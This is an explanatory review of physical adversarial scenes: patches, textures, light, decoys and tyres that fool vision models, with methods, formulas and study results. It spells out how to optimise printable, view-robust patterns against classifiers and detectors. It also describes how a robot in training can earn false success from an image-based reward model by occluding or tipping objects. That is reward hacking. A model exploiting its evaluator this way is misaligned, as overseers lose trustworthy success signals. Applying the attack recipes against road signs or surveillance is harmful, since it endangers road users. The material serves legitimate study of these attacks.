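# Physical adversarial scenes that fool machine perception without touching the sensor

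## What is a physical adversarial scene, and how does it differ from tampering with the camera?

A physical adversarial scene is an arrangement of real objects, surfaces, light or words that makes a vision model err even though the camera records the scene accurately. The lens is clean and nobody has touched the software. The mistake happens when the model interprets the photograph. Such scenes are a kind of adversarial example, an input chosen to make a model give a wrong output. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, a survey by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022, with revisions up to January 2026), dates the first physical attacks on face recognition and traffic signs to 2016–2018. More than half of the 68 papers it sorts by task concern self-driving.

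In one case outside the laboratory, satellite pictures from the autumn of 2023 showed Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Russian air base Engels-2 with tyres laid over their wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, spoke about tyres on aircraft at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She gave the example of a model that searches overhead pictures for planes. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (CSIS, transcript of *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024).

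This is her account, not a measured result, and she named no model and gave no detection rate. She also did not name Russia. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) links her remark to the bombers at Engels-2. Those seekers compare images taken in flight with a stored library of target images, which is a different task from searching satellite photographs, so her remark does not establish whether the tyres work against missiles. An earlier War Zone article, *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, said it was unknown how well the tactic worked.

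The war did not provide a clean test of the tyres either. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck more than 40 aircraft at Russian bases, including Tu-95s, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that footage from the drones shows tyres on the targets. But Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reports that human operators worked alongside the drones' software, which took over when the signal dropped. An operator who can recognise a bomber under tyres removes the weakness that Moore described.

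### From the scene to the verdict

A machine perception system takes several steps to label a parked bomber "aircraft". Light from the scene enters a camera, the camera makes an image, and a model processes the image and outputs a label. Someone who wants a wrong label can interfere at any step.

Let *s* be the scene, consisting of the objects, their surfaces and positions, and any added light. Let *t* be the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle, weather and exposure. A working camera turns these into an image, *R(s,t)*. The evaluator *f*, which is any model that turns an image into a verdict, then outputs *f(R(s,t))*. If *y(s)* is the true answer about the scene, then *s* is adversarial for *f* under conditions *t* when *f(R(s,t)) ≠ y(s)* and a person, or a process of search or training, produced *s*. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

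| Link in the chain | Example of interference | What changes | Physical adversarial scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Tyres on a wing, a patch on a road sign | *s* | Yes |
| Light on the scene | A projected pattern, a cast shadow | *s* | Yes |
| Camera | A sticker or scratch on the lens, a laser aimed into it | *R* | No |
| Image | Edited pixels, a replaced video feed | the image after *R* has made it | No |
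| Model | Altered weights, poisoned training data | *f* | No |
| Verdict | An overwritten score | the output of *f* | No |

Wei and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They call an attack physical if it acts before the camera has formed the image and digital if it acts on the pixels afterwards, so a translucent film on the lens counts as physical. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) divides physical attacks into those on the scene, those that inject light during capture, and those on the camera's own optics. The paper's own attack is of the third kind and uses small scratches designed for a lens or its protective cover. The scratches look like ordinary wear, but when a bright light such as a headlamp strikes them, they throw a streak across the image. On recorded driving data, the streaks led models that estimate distance from a single image to place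 vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away.

Tampering with the lens is a serious attack, but the owner can address it by inspecting the lens. It also affects only one camera, whereas every passing car encounters an altered road sign. When the deception is in the scene itself, the owner can install a perfect camera and still get the same wrong answer.

The distinction is harder to draw for attacks that use light. A projector that casts a pattern onto a stop sign changes the sign's appearance, and the camera records that appearance correctly. Infrared light on a sign also changes the scene, even though people cannot see it, because the sensor records light that is really there. Rapidly flickering LEDs are a less clear case. Many cameras read their sensors row by row, and Wei and colleagues describe an attack that times the flicker to produce stripes in the image that no observer sees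 on the object. The lamps are in the scene, but the stripes result from the sensor's timing, so this attack is closer to camera tampering.

An authenticated camera attaches a cryptographic signature to each picture so that anyone can check whether the picture was later changed. This does not help against an adversarial scene, because the picture accurately records what was in front of the camera. The signature passes the check, and the model still gets the picture wrong.

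The notation uses *s* for the whole scene so that, unlike a common definition, it covers scenes with no added pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the attacked image as *x + R(M(δ),c)*, where *x* is the clean image, *δ* the computed pattern, *M* its manufacture (printing, say) and *R* its recapture by a camera under conditions *c*. This formula usefully accounts for how printing and photographing both degrade a pattern. But it assumes there is a pattern to add, so it doesn't cover a chair tipped on its side or a cup half hidden behind a box.

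### The models and the agents

A vision model calculates its output from an image's pixel values, using a large set of numbers called weights that are set during training. A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "aircraft". A detector also locates objects, giving each one a rectangle around it called a bounding box, a category and a confidence score (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*).

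The confidence score usually runs from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses a threshold below which the detector doesn't report an object. An attacker can therefore hide an object by lowering its score below that threshold. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, give an example with fighter jets seen from above and a threshold of 0.4. When squares of random noise were pasted on the jets, the detector still found all but one, with scores from 0.45 to 0.78; the jet it missed scored 0.23. When computed patches were used instead, the detector found none of the jets. Most scored between 0.01 and 0.04, and the highest score was 0.14.

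Computing such a patch usually relies on the gradient, which lists how fast the model's output would change if each pixel in an image became slightly brighter or darker. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the gradient and use it to adjust a pattern step by step to lower the score. Someone without the weights has to try inputs and watch the outputs, which is called black-box search.

Engineers can also use an evaluator to train another system. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the software that moves a robot arm, tries actions and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. For some tasks, engineers can compute the reward from the state of the world, such as the coordinates of a block in a simulator. This is called a ground-truth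 reward. For other tasks, such as folding a shirt neatly, no simple formula exists, so engineers train a reward model, a learned evaluator whose score serves as the reward.

When a reward model works from camera images, the agent's actions change *s*, the camera produces *R(s,t)*, and the agent receives *f(R(s,t))* as its reward. The true state *y(s)* does not enter the calculation. A false success is an outcome that *f* scores as a success even though the task is not done.

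### What a scene-maker can change

The most common tool is a printed patch, a pattern of limited size that someone sticks on an object or places near it. Patches are cheap and easy to install, but Wang, Yao and colleagues note that they work only from particular views and fit poorly on curved surfaces.

An adversarial texture covers the whole surface of a car or garment so that it works from many angles. Clothing folds and moves with the wearer, and *AdvScene* (2026) reviews designs that account for this by modeling body pose and the deformation of cloth. Full-size trials on vehicles are expensive and risky. According to Wei and colleagues, most studies of vehicle camouflage use simulators or toy cars.

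Light and shadow can change how an object looks without anyone touching it. A projector can throw a pattern onto a sign, and a piece of card can cast a shadow on one. Wei and colleagues used a search to position the corners of triangular shadows on traffic signs and report a 95% success rate. Strong daylight can wash out a projection, so these methods depend heavily on *t*.

Ordinary objects, such as the tyres, can fool machine perception through their placement alone. In another example from the same survey, researchers attacked face recognition with common cartoon stickers. They kept the printed design unchanged and searched only for where on the face to put the stickers and how far to rotate them.

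Sometimes nothing new enters the scene. A familiar object can take on an unfamiliar outline when its pose changes, as when a chair lies on its back, or when the camera's viewpoint changes. Strictly, moving the camera alters *t* and not *s*, but the camera still records accurately after it is moved. In occlusion, one thing hides part of another, as a camouflage net does, or a robot's gripper held between the camera and the object it is supposed to grasp.

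Finally, a scene can include misleading text. In a typographic attack, the model uses words in an image as evidence of what the image shows, so if a box carries a label naming a different product, the model may identify it as that product. This matters most for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input and output text or scores.

Wei and colleagues sort the forms of attack into patches, optical attacks and 3D-printed objects. These categories suit a literature about things that attackers manufacture, but they don't easily cover a tipped chair or a badly placed gripper, which an agent can produce without printing or planning anything.

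### Computed patterns and look-alikes

How a scene was designed matters as much as what it contains. Some scenes carry a pattern computed to fool a particular model. Others mislead a model by resembling something else, or by hiding or disguising the features it relies on.

The aerial test by Adhikari and colleagues separates the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the plane, because it compared each computed patch with a square of random noise of the same size. It measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and counted the result on untouched images as 100%. The small patch was a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the plane's bounding box, so it covered 1% of the box. Noise of that size lowered average precision to 94.0%, while the computed pattern lowered it to 37.8%, so nearly all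 of the loss came from the pattern. With patches twice as wide and twice as high, noise lowered average precision to 52.3% and the computed pattern lowered it to 5.6%, so about half of the loss came from covering part of the plane.

The team tested the patches digitally, by pasting them into aerial and satellite images, and did not print one for a real aircraft. The results therefore show how well a computed pattern works under favourable conditions, but give little indication of how well it would work on an airfield.

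A computed pattern can also be obvious to anything except the model it targets. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) found that patches meant to hide vehicles from a detector were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles, and questioned whether such patches should be called camouflage.

Painted decoys work differently. Russian crews have painted aircraft outlines on the concrete at several bases. Militarnyi's *Russians draw Tu-95MS strategic bombers at Engels air base* explains that the trick needs a satellite directly overhead and a low-resolution picture, since a sharper image shows that detail and shadows are missing. Context can also give the decoys away. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) describes helicopters parked on top of the painted jets.

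A good decoy *s* and a real aircraft *s′* give almost the same image, *R(s,t) ≈ R(s′,t)*. No evaluator, however well trained, could tell them apart using that image, and neither could a human analyst. Distinguishing them requires a different *t*, such as a lower angle or a better lens. With a computed patch, the image still contains plenty of evidence that a plane is there, so the error is in *f*.

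The tyres fall between these cases. A person looking at the photographs still sees a bomber, so the camera captured enough information to identify it. But nothing public suggests that anyone computed where to put the tyres, and the simplest explanation of Moore's account is that the models' training data included few aircraft with black circles on their wings. Her remedy fits that explanation, since she wanted users to label the new pictures and retrain the model. She expected the adversary to respond by putting something else on top.

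A scene made of ordinary materials can still be a computed one. The cartoon stickers were ordinary objects, but the researchers chose their positions by testing them against a model. The distinction matters most when an agent in training produces the scene. A robot can block a camera or tip a cup by accident and receive a high score for it, but to produce a finely tuned pattern of colours it needs a way to make the pattern and a great many informative trials. Because a false success could come from either, telling them apart requires a control like the squares of noise. For the tyres, the control would be to test the same model on the same aircraft with plain tarpaulins covering an equal area of wing.

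## How is a patch or texture designed to keep working when it is photographed?

To hide a real fighter jet, the patches that Adhikari and colleagues computed would have to work after being printed and then photographed through weather, from a distance and at an unknown angle. Printing, weather, distance, angle and the camera each change the colours that reach the model, and the earliest adversarial examples did not account for any of them.

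Those early examples are digital images with changes too faint for most people to notice. One of the simplest ways to make them, the fast gradient sign method, takes the gradient of the model's error and shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the error:

*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x,y))*

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *J* the error and *ε* the size of the shift. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and *ε* is often between 2 and 16.

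Shifts this small can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model's score is the sum of 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001. Moving every pixel by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 100, while moving each one in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.3, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. The faint pattern therefore depends on the pixel shifts matching the signs of the weights, and printing disturbs that match.

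Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, measured how much printing and scanning distorts a pattern. The average error was 22.9 per pixel, whereas they had fooled a face-recognition model by changing each pixel of the face in digital photographs by only 1.7 on average. Errors this large don't necessarily defeat the attack. In the plain sum above, random errors of 23 per pixel would move the score by only about 7, while an aligned shift of 1.7 would move it by 170. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, and printing errors are not purely random, so the attack had to be tested by experiment.

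### Photographing the printouts

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether altered pictures still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. The team printed clean and altered pictures side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. A program used QR codes in the corners to find and crop each picture. They then ran the crops through Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each condition used 102 randomly chosen pictures, and the team did nothing to help the alterations survive printing and photographing.

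They compared the fast method with two slower ones. The basic iterative method repeats the fast method in small steps. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but pushes the image towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the results for *ε* = 16. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial pictures that the model labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed.

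| Method | Correct labels, altered files | Correct labels, photographs of altered pictures | Correct labels, photographs of clean pictures | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The ranking reverses on paper, where the least-likely-class method, almost perfect on the computer, was the weakest. With a smaller shift of 4, its destruction rate reached 90.3%. Kurakin and his co-authors suggest that the iterative methods make such finely coordinated pixel changes that the camera cannot preserve them. Two further findings support this. When they selected only pictures whose digital versions had fooled the model with at least 80% confidence, the basic iterative method did worse on paper, with a destruction rate of 60.0%. When they simulated single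 distortions, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80–90% of those from the iterative methods.

The attack was easier in this experiment because the photographer held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that nobody had tested these printouts under more extreme changes of view. The altered picture also filled the whole crop, including the background, whereas someone who puts a sticker on an object controls only the sticker.

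Ordinary perturbations did worse in a later test, reported in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). The researchers printed six pictures and took 113 photographs with an iPhone 13 Pro. Printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations, and the model labelled the pictures correctly. The researchers then calculated the error from the model's predictions on the photographed printouts instead of on the files. In many cases the model's accuracy on the photographs fell to zero, although the same patterns were poor at fooling it as files. The test used only six pictures, but it shows that even a faint pattern can survive being printed and photographed if the calculation accounts for the printer and camera.

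Most physical attacks use a visible patch or texture instead of a faint, noise-like change, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. A camera can record more of a bolder pattern, but the pattern still has to work from more than one position.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by changing what the computer maximizes. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that does well on average over many simulated photographs. Write *s(p)* for the scene with pattern *p* in it, and *T* for the range of viewing conditions that the designer expects. In the notation used so far, the method seeks

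*p\* = argmax over p of E[ log P(target | R(s(p),t)) ]*, with *t* drawn at random from *T*.

*P* is the probability the model gives to the wrong label the attacker wants, and *E* is the average over the draws. Athalye and colleagues also subtract a penalty for how different the object looks, measured in a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences. They average this penalty over views too, because the difference that matters is the one in the photograph.

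Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so a program estimates it from samples. One step of the optimization goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of viewing conditions from *T*. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40. Computing new poses is slow, so they reused up to 32 from the previous step and added at least 8 new ones.
2. It renders the object, with the current pattern on it, under each of these conditions.
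3. The target model scores each rendered image, and the program averages the results.
4. Working backwards through the model and the renderer, the program calculates the gradient of this average for the colours in the pattern.
5. It moves each colour a little in the direction that raises the average, and resets any value that has left the permitted range.

The optimisation then samples new conditions and repeats. Over many steps, it discards colour changes that help in one pose but hurt in the others.

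To see what the averaging does, suppose there are four views, and the model switches to the wrong label when a pattern raises the target score by at least 1. Pattern P raises the score by 6 in the first view and lowers it by 2 in each of the others. Pattern Q raises it by 1.5 in all four.

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | Mean change | Views fooled | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
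| P | +6 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −2.29 |
| Q | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −0.47 |
| U | +10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.75 | 1 | −1.60 |

An attacker who optimized for the first view alone would choose P over Q and fool the model only from that view. By averaging over all four views, the attacker would instead choose Q, which fools the model from every one of them.

Pattern U shows why the formula contains a logarithm. U has a higher mean change than Q because of its huge effect in one view, but it fails in the other three. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so extra confidence in a view that already works adds almost nothing to the score, while each failure still lowers it substantially. The last column assumes that the target's probability follows a standard logistic curve and passes one half when the change reaches 1. Q does clearly better than U on that measure.

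Athalye and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They gave each picture a random target label and tested each altered picture under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the model gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct one 0.9% of the time. It labelled the unaltered pictures correctly in 70.0% of the same tests.

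These tests drew their conditions from the same range as the optimization, such as rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. The method doesn't guarantee that a pattern will work outside that range. A wider range generally requires a more visible pattern, and if the range is too wide, no pattern will work.

### One patch for any background

To make a patch that works in unfamiliar scenes, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained it to succeed on average across different background pictures, positions, rotations and sizes. They also trained one patch against five ImageNet classifiers at once, so that it would not depend on the peculiarities of a single network.

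The patch was tested by pasting it at random places in 400 pictures for each patch size. The control was a picture of a real toaster, the class the patch was meant to imitate, pasted in the same way. The patch worked far better than the toaster, so it was doing more than covering part of the picture or showing the model a familiar object.

The researchers then printed the sticker and tested it on a table with a banana. Without the sticker, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. This photograph and an accompanying video are the physical evidence, and the paper gives no success rate over a series of real photographs. The sticker also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the image.

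Brown and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the patch is so effective. An ImageNet classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. If that is right, a detector, which labels objects separately, should label the patch a "toaster" and still find the banana.

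### Colours that a printer can make

The calculation so far allows the pattern to have any colours, so the result can include colours that no printer can produce, in places that the attacker can't reach. Designers prevent this with extra constraints, usually penalties added to the objective.

The simplest constraint is an area mask, a grid of ones and zeros laid over the image. The program multiplies the pattern by the mask, which removes changes outside the permitted area. For a road sign, the mask limits changes to the sign itself, because someone with stickers can't alter the sky behind it as a digital attack can. The background will also change as the car approaches.

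For colour, Sharif and colleagues introduced a non-printability score. They printed a palette covering a fifth of the available colours, photographed it, and reduced the results to 30 representative printable colours. The score for one pixel is the product of its distances from all the printable colours:

*NPS(q) = |q − c₁| × |q − c₂| × … × |q − c₃₀|*

If the pixel *q* matches any colour in the set, one distance is zero and so is the whole product. For a printer with only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a requested grey of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a requested grey of 0.2 scores 0. Adding the scores of all pixels gives a penalty that pushes the pattern towards printable colours. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so the team mapped requested colours to actual ones and used the map to correct the file before printing.

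Athalye and colleagues could not rely on such a map because the colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next. Instead, they included random colour errors in the simulated conditions, so averaging over those conditions produced a pattern that tolerated the errors.

A further penalty deals with smoothness. Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so a pattern made of such differences may not survive. Total variation adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours:

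*TV(p) = Σ √[(pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]*

The penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a single row, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total of 3 and 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total of 1, although both contain the same amount of black and white. The penalty therefore favours the second row, whose larger blocks remain visible from further away.

The attacker may also want people to ignore the pattern. Brown and colleagues limited how far a patch could depart from a chosen starting picture, and one version, which resembled a tie-dye peace sign, kept much of its effect. Others shape the mask like graffiti. All these requirements compete, and *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trilemma between effectiveness, stealth and robustness that usually forces existing methods to compromise. Stealth is the least tested of the three in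 the early work. Sharif and colleagues considered their design inconspicuous, but acknowledged that only a study with human observers could measure that. Their follow-up to the eyeglass work, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), generalized the approach to let designers add such requirements as further objectives.

### The eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues designed a pattern for a pair of glasses to be both printable and smooth. Their method predates expectation over transformation but uses part of the same approach. They optimized one pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer. To account for the glasses slipping, they also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step.

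Three of the researchers wore the printed frames to try to fool two face-recognition networks that the team had trained, one to recognize 10 people and one to recognize 143, including the wearers. The frames covered about 6% of the face image and cost about 22 cents a pair to print. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

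When the aim was only to avoid recognition, five of the six combinations of wearer and network succeeded in 97–100% of photographs. The sixth failed completely at first. Its wearer was the only person in the smaller network's training set who had worn glasses, and the researchers suspect the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised his success rate to 80%.

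Impersonating a particular person was less predictable. Two wearers passed as their assigned celebrities in every photograph, while two other attempts succeeded in about 88% of photographs and two in about 16%. Success also depended on the confidence threshold. One wearer passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of photographs, but in only 48.48% when the network's confidence had to be at least 0.85.

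The avoidance results are limited evidence that the computed pattern mattered, because the baseline photographs showed the wearers without the frames rather than with plain or randomly coloured ones. In a separate digital trial on a commercial face-recognition service, randomly coloured glasses were enough to prevent recognition in several images. The impersonations are stronger evidence, because an arbitrary pair of glasses is unlikely to make a network identify the wearer as one preselected person out of 143 in every photograph, as the computed frames did for two wearers.

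### Textures on solid objects

Glasses seen from the front are nearly flat, so tilting and scaling a flat picture can imitate how they look. This doesn't work for an object that someone can walk around, because moving hides some of the surface and reveals more, and the pattern foreshortens as it turns away. The program must instead use a renderer, software that calculates how a three-dimensional object looks from a given position. The renderer has to be differentiable, which means the program can also calculate how the image would change if a colour on the surface changed.

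To pass gradients from the rendered image back to the texture, Athalye and colleagues treated each pixel, for a fixed pose and fixed lighting, as a weighted mixture of texture points plus a constant. In matrix form the image is *Mx + b*, where *x* is the texture, *M* records which texture points appear where, and *b* supplies the background. If a pixel is 70% texture point A and 30% texture point B, then 70% of its gradient goes to A and 30% to B. Points on the far side of the object get no gradient in that pose. The program recomputes *M* and *b* for each new pose, and over thousands of sampled poses, the gradients reach the whole surface.

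The attack was tested in simulation on ten objects, including a sofa, a taxi and a teddy bear, with 20 random target labels for each. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of random poses, but this rate varied widely and was much lower for some combinations of object and target.

Real materials don't fit *Mx + b* exactly. On a glossy surface, reflections move across the pattern as the viewer moves, which no fixed mixture of texture colours can reproduce. The team allowed for such effects with random variation rather than modelling them in detail. They multiplied brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and added camera noise.

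This crude approximation was good enough for two real objects. The team 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed to make Inception v3 label it "rifle", and a baseball with a texture computed for "espresso". They walked around each object and took 100 photographs of it. The model labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognized a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31, and recognized a baseball in 10. The model recognized prints with ordinary colours every time, so neither the shape nor the printing process explains the errors.

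Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. The turtle's second most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster", and the model sometimes labelled the baseball "coffee". So the texture had pushed the model towards a group of related labels, and when the model didn't give the target label, it usually didn't give the correct one either.

### Road signs and real photographs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, optimized their pattern over photographs of real road signs, because a simulation can leave out something that matters. The photographs were taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and the team added synthetic crops and brightness changes. When a photograph showed the sign at an angle, the program applied the same transformation to the pattern.

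A preliminary run determined where the stickers should go. It let the pattern spread over the whole sign but penalized it in a way that concentrated the changes in a few places, which revealed the areas where the classifier was most sensitive. A second run computed the final pattern inside a mask over those areas. The stickers were black and white and looked like graffiti or abstract art.

The team attacked two sign classifiers it had built, one trained on American signs and one mainly on German signs. In stationary tests, the researchers photographed a stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted a success only if the classifier recognized the clean sign from the same position. The abstract stickers made the American classifier output "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. A version with graffiti lettering worked from 10 positions, and all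 five failures were at 10 feet or less.

The researchers then mounted a phone on a car and filmed the sign as they drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, starting about 250 feet away. They checked every tenth frame, and the abstract stickers produced the intended label in 84.8% of those frames. The figure was 87.5% with stickers computed for the other classifier.

These numbers come from classifying pictures of signs that the researchers had cropped by hand. When they cropped pseudo-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the American classifier gave the intended label 70% of the time and the other classifier 60%. Any wrong label could still be dangerous, and the two classifiers gave one 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The tests didn't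 measure whether the stickers would fool a complete vehicle, which has to find a sign before it can classify it.

Optimizing over photographs captures the real printer, paint and light, but someone has to take and prepare the pictures for every object. It also suits flat signs better than curved objects such as turtles, because no simple rule predicts where each point of a pattern on a curved surface will appear in a given photograph. A renderer supplies that information.

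### What newer renderers have changed

Athalye and colleagues started with ready-made 3D models from the internet, but newer techniques can build a model from photographs. A neural radiance field is a small network trained on pictures of a scene to predict the colour and density at any point in it. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Both can produce views that no camera took, and both are differentiable, so an attacker can work on a copy of a particular real object or place. This reduces the trade-off between the realism of photographs and the flexibility of simulation.

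*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 28 works on attacks of this kind and related methods. Most often, the works altered texture (15), followed by an object's shape (7) and its pose (5), while only two altered the lighting. The same gradient can guide any of these changes, so an attacker can also use a renderer to search for scenes with no added pattern. The survey cites a 2019 result that Inception v3 misclassified objects in 97% of possible poses, although it recognized them in their usual ones. When a texture is tested from every angle, some of the errors may therefore come from the pose rather than the texture. In simulated tests by Athalye and colleagues, the model recognized objects with their original colours in only 68.8% of poses.

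Early vehicle camouflage methods painted a computed texture onto a simulated car. RAUCA, a 2024 method, adds a network that extracts environmental conditions from the scene, so the optimization accounts for them when rendering the texture.

Rendered scenes still differ from real ones. Hull and colleagues found that current methods make only basic adjustments to lighting and the camera, and mostly leave out coloured light, complex shadows, lens distortion and exposure. Differentiable renderers also often lack the features of a full driving simulator, so researchers may compute a texture in one program and test it in another. This can reveal a texture that relies on the quirks of a single renderer, but it doesn't test the texture in the physical world.

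Manufacturing cost also limits the designs. Covering a whole car with a printed texture is expensive, so some researchers use a "sticker mode" that changes only a small area, such as a door. This makes the pattern cheaper to produce, but it is no longer visible from all around the car, which was the reason for using a texture.

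## How well do these attacks work on real systems outside the laboratory?

The road-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues fooled classifiers on pictures already cropped to the sign, but the software in a moving car has to find the sign, and it gets many frames to do so as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this movement would defeat the attacks then known, because a pattern that worked at one distance might not work at another.

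One team computed altered stop signs to fool YOLO, a popular detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with the basic iterative method, compared with 65% of clean ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the alteration no longer made much difference. The team also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, and the detector rarely mislabelled them. They reasoned that a car could therefore take a majority vote over recent frames, and that adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone found a pattern that worked from most views.

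The experiment did not show whether such a pattern existed, because the team did not use a method that averages over viewpoints. The result at 1.5 metres is also weak evidence, since YOLO missed most of the clean signs at that distance. The attack sometimes worked better from farther away. With patterns computed by the fast method for a sign classifier, YOLO's detection rate at 0.5 metres was 70% of its rate for clean signs, but at 1.5 metres it was only 23%, probably because these patterns were coarser.

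The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues accounted for viewpoint, but they had little effect on object detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that YOLO and Faster R-CNN found the altered signs in that team's own pictures and videos about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing a picture around a sign removes most of the change in size and angle. A detector's box, however, rarely fits an object exactly, so the pattern's position in the box shifts slightly from frame to frame. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that it was impossible.

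But within months, three of the four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had made patterns that fooled both detectors, on physical objects as well as in digital images, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted their own method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells, proposes five boxes for each, and reports a stop sign if any one box has a high enough stop-sign score. Their program therefore lowered the highest stop-sign score among all 1,805 boxes, while moving and turning the sign at random in the simulated scene. The team filmed the printed results, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

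| Pattern and place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Full poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Two stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Full poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The team computed the patterns using only YOLO v2, so the right-hand column shows how well they worked on a different detector. The figures have no baseline because the results don't include an unaltered sign filmed in the same way.

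*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) compared altered stop signs with a real one. The team applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, placed a real stop sign next to each of three printed ones, and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles an hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It labelled the altered signs "stop sign" in only 1 of 1,217 frames, so a majority vote across frames would not have helped. Getting the detector to output a chosen wrong label was harder. One sign was designed to be detected as a person, and the detector labelled it "person" in 190 of 405 frames and mostly reported nothing in the rest. The attack also failed in an indoor test from 5 feet away and 60 degrees to the side, where the detector recognised all three signs because the team had not simulated such steep angles.

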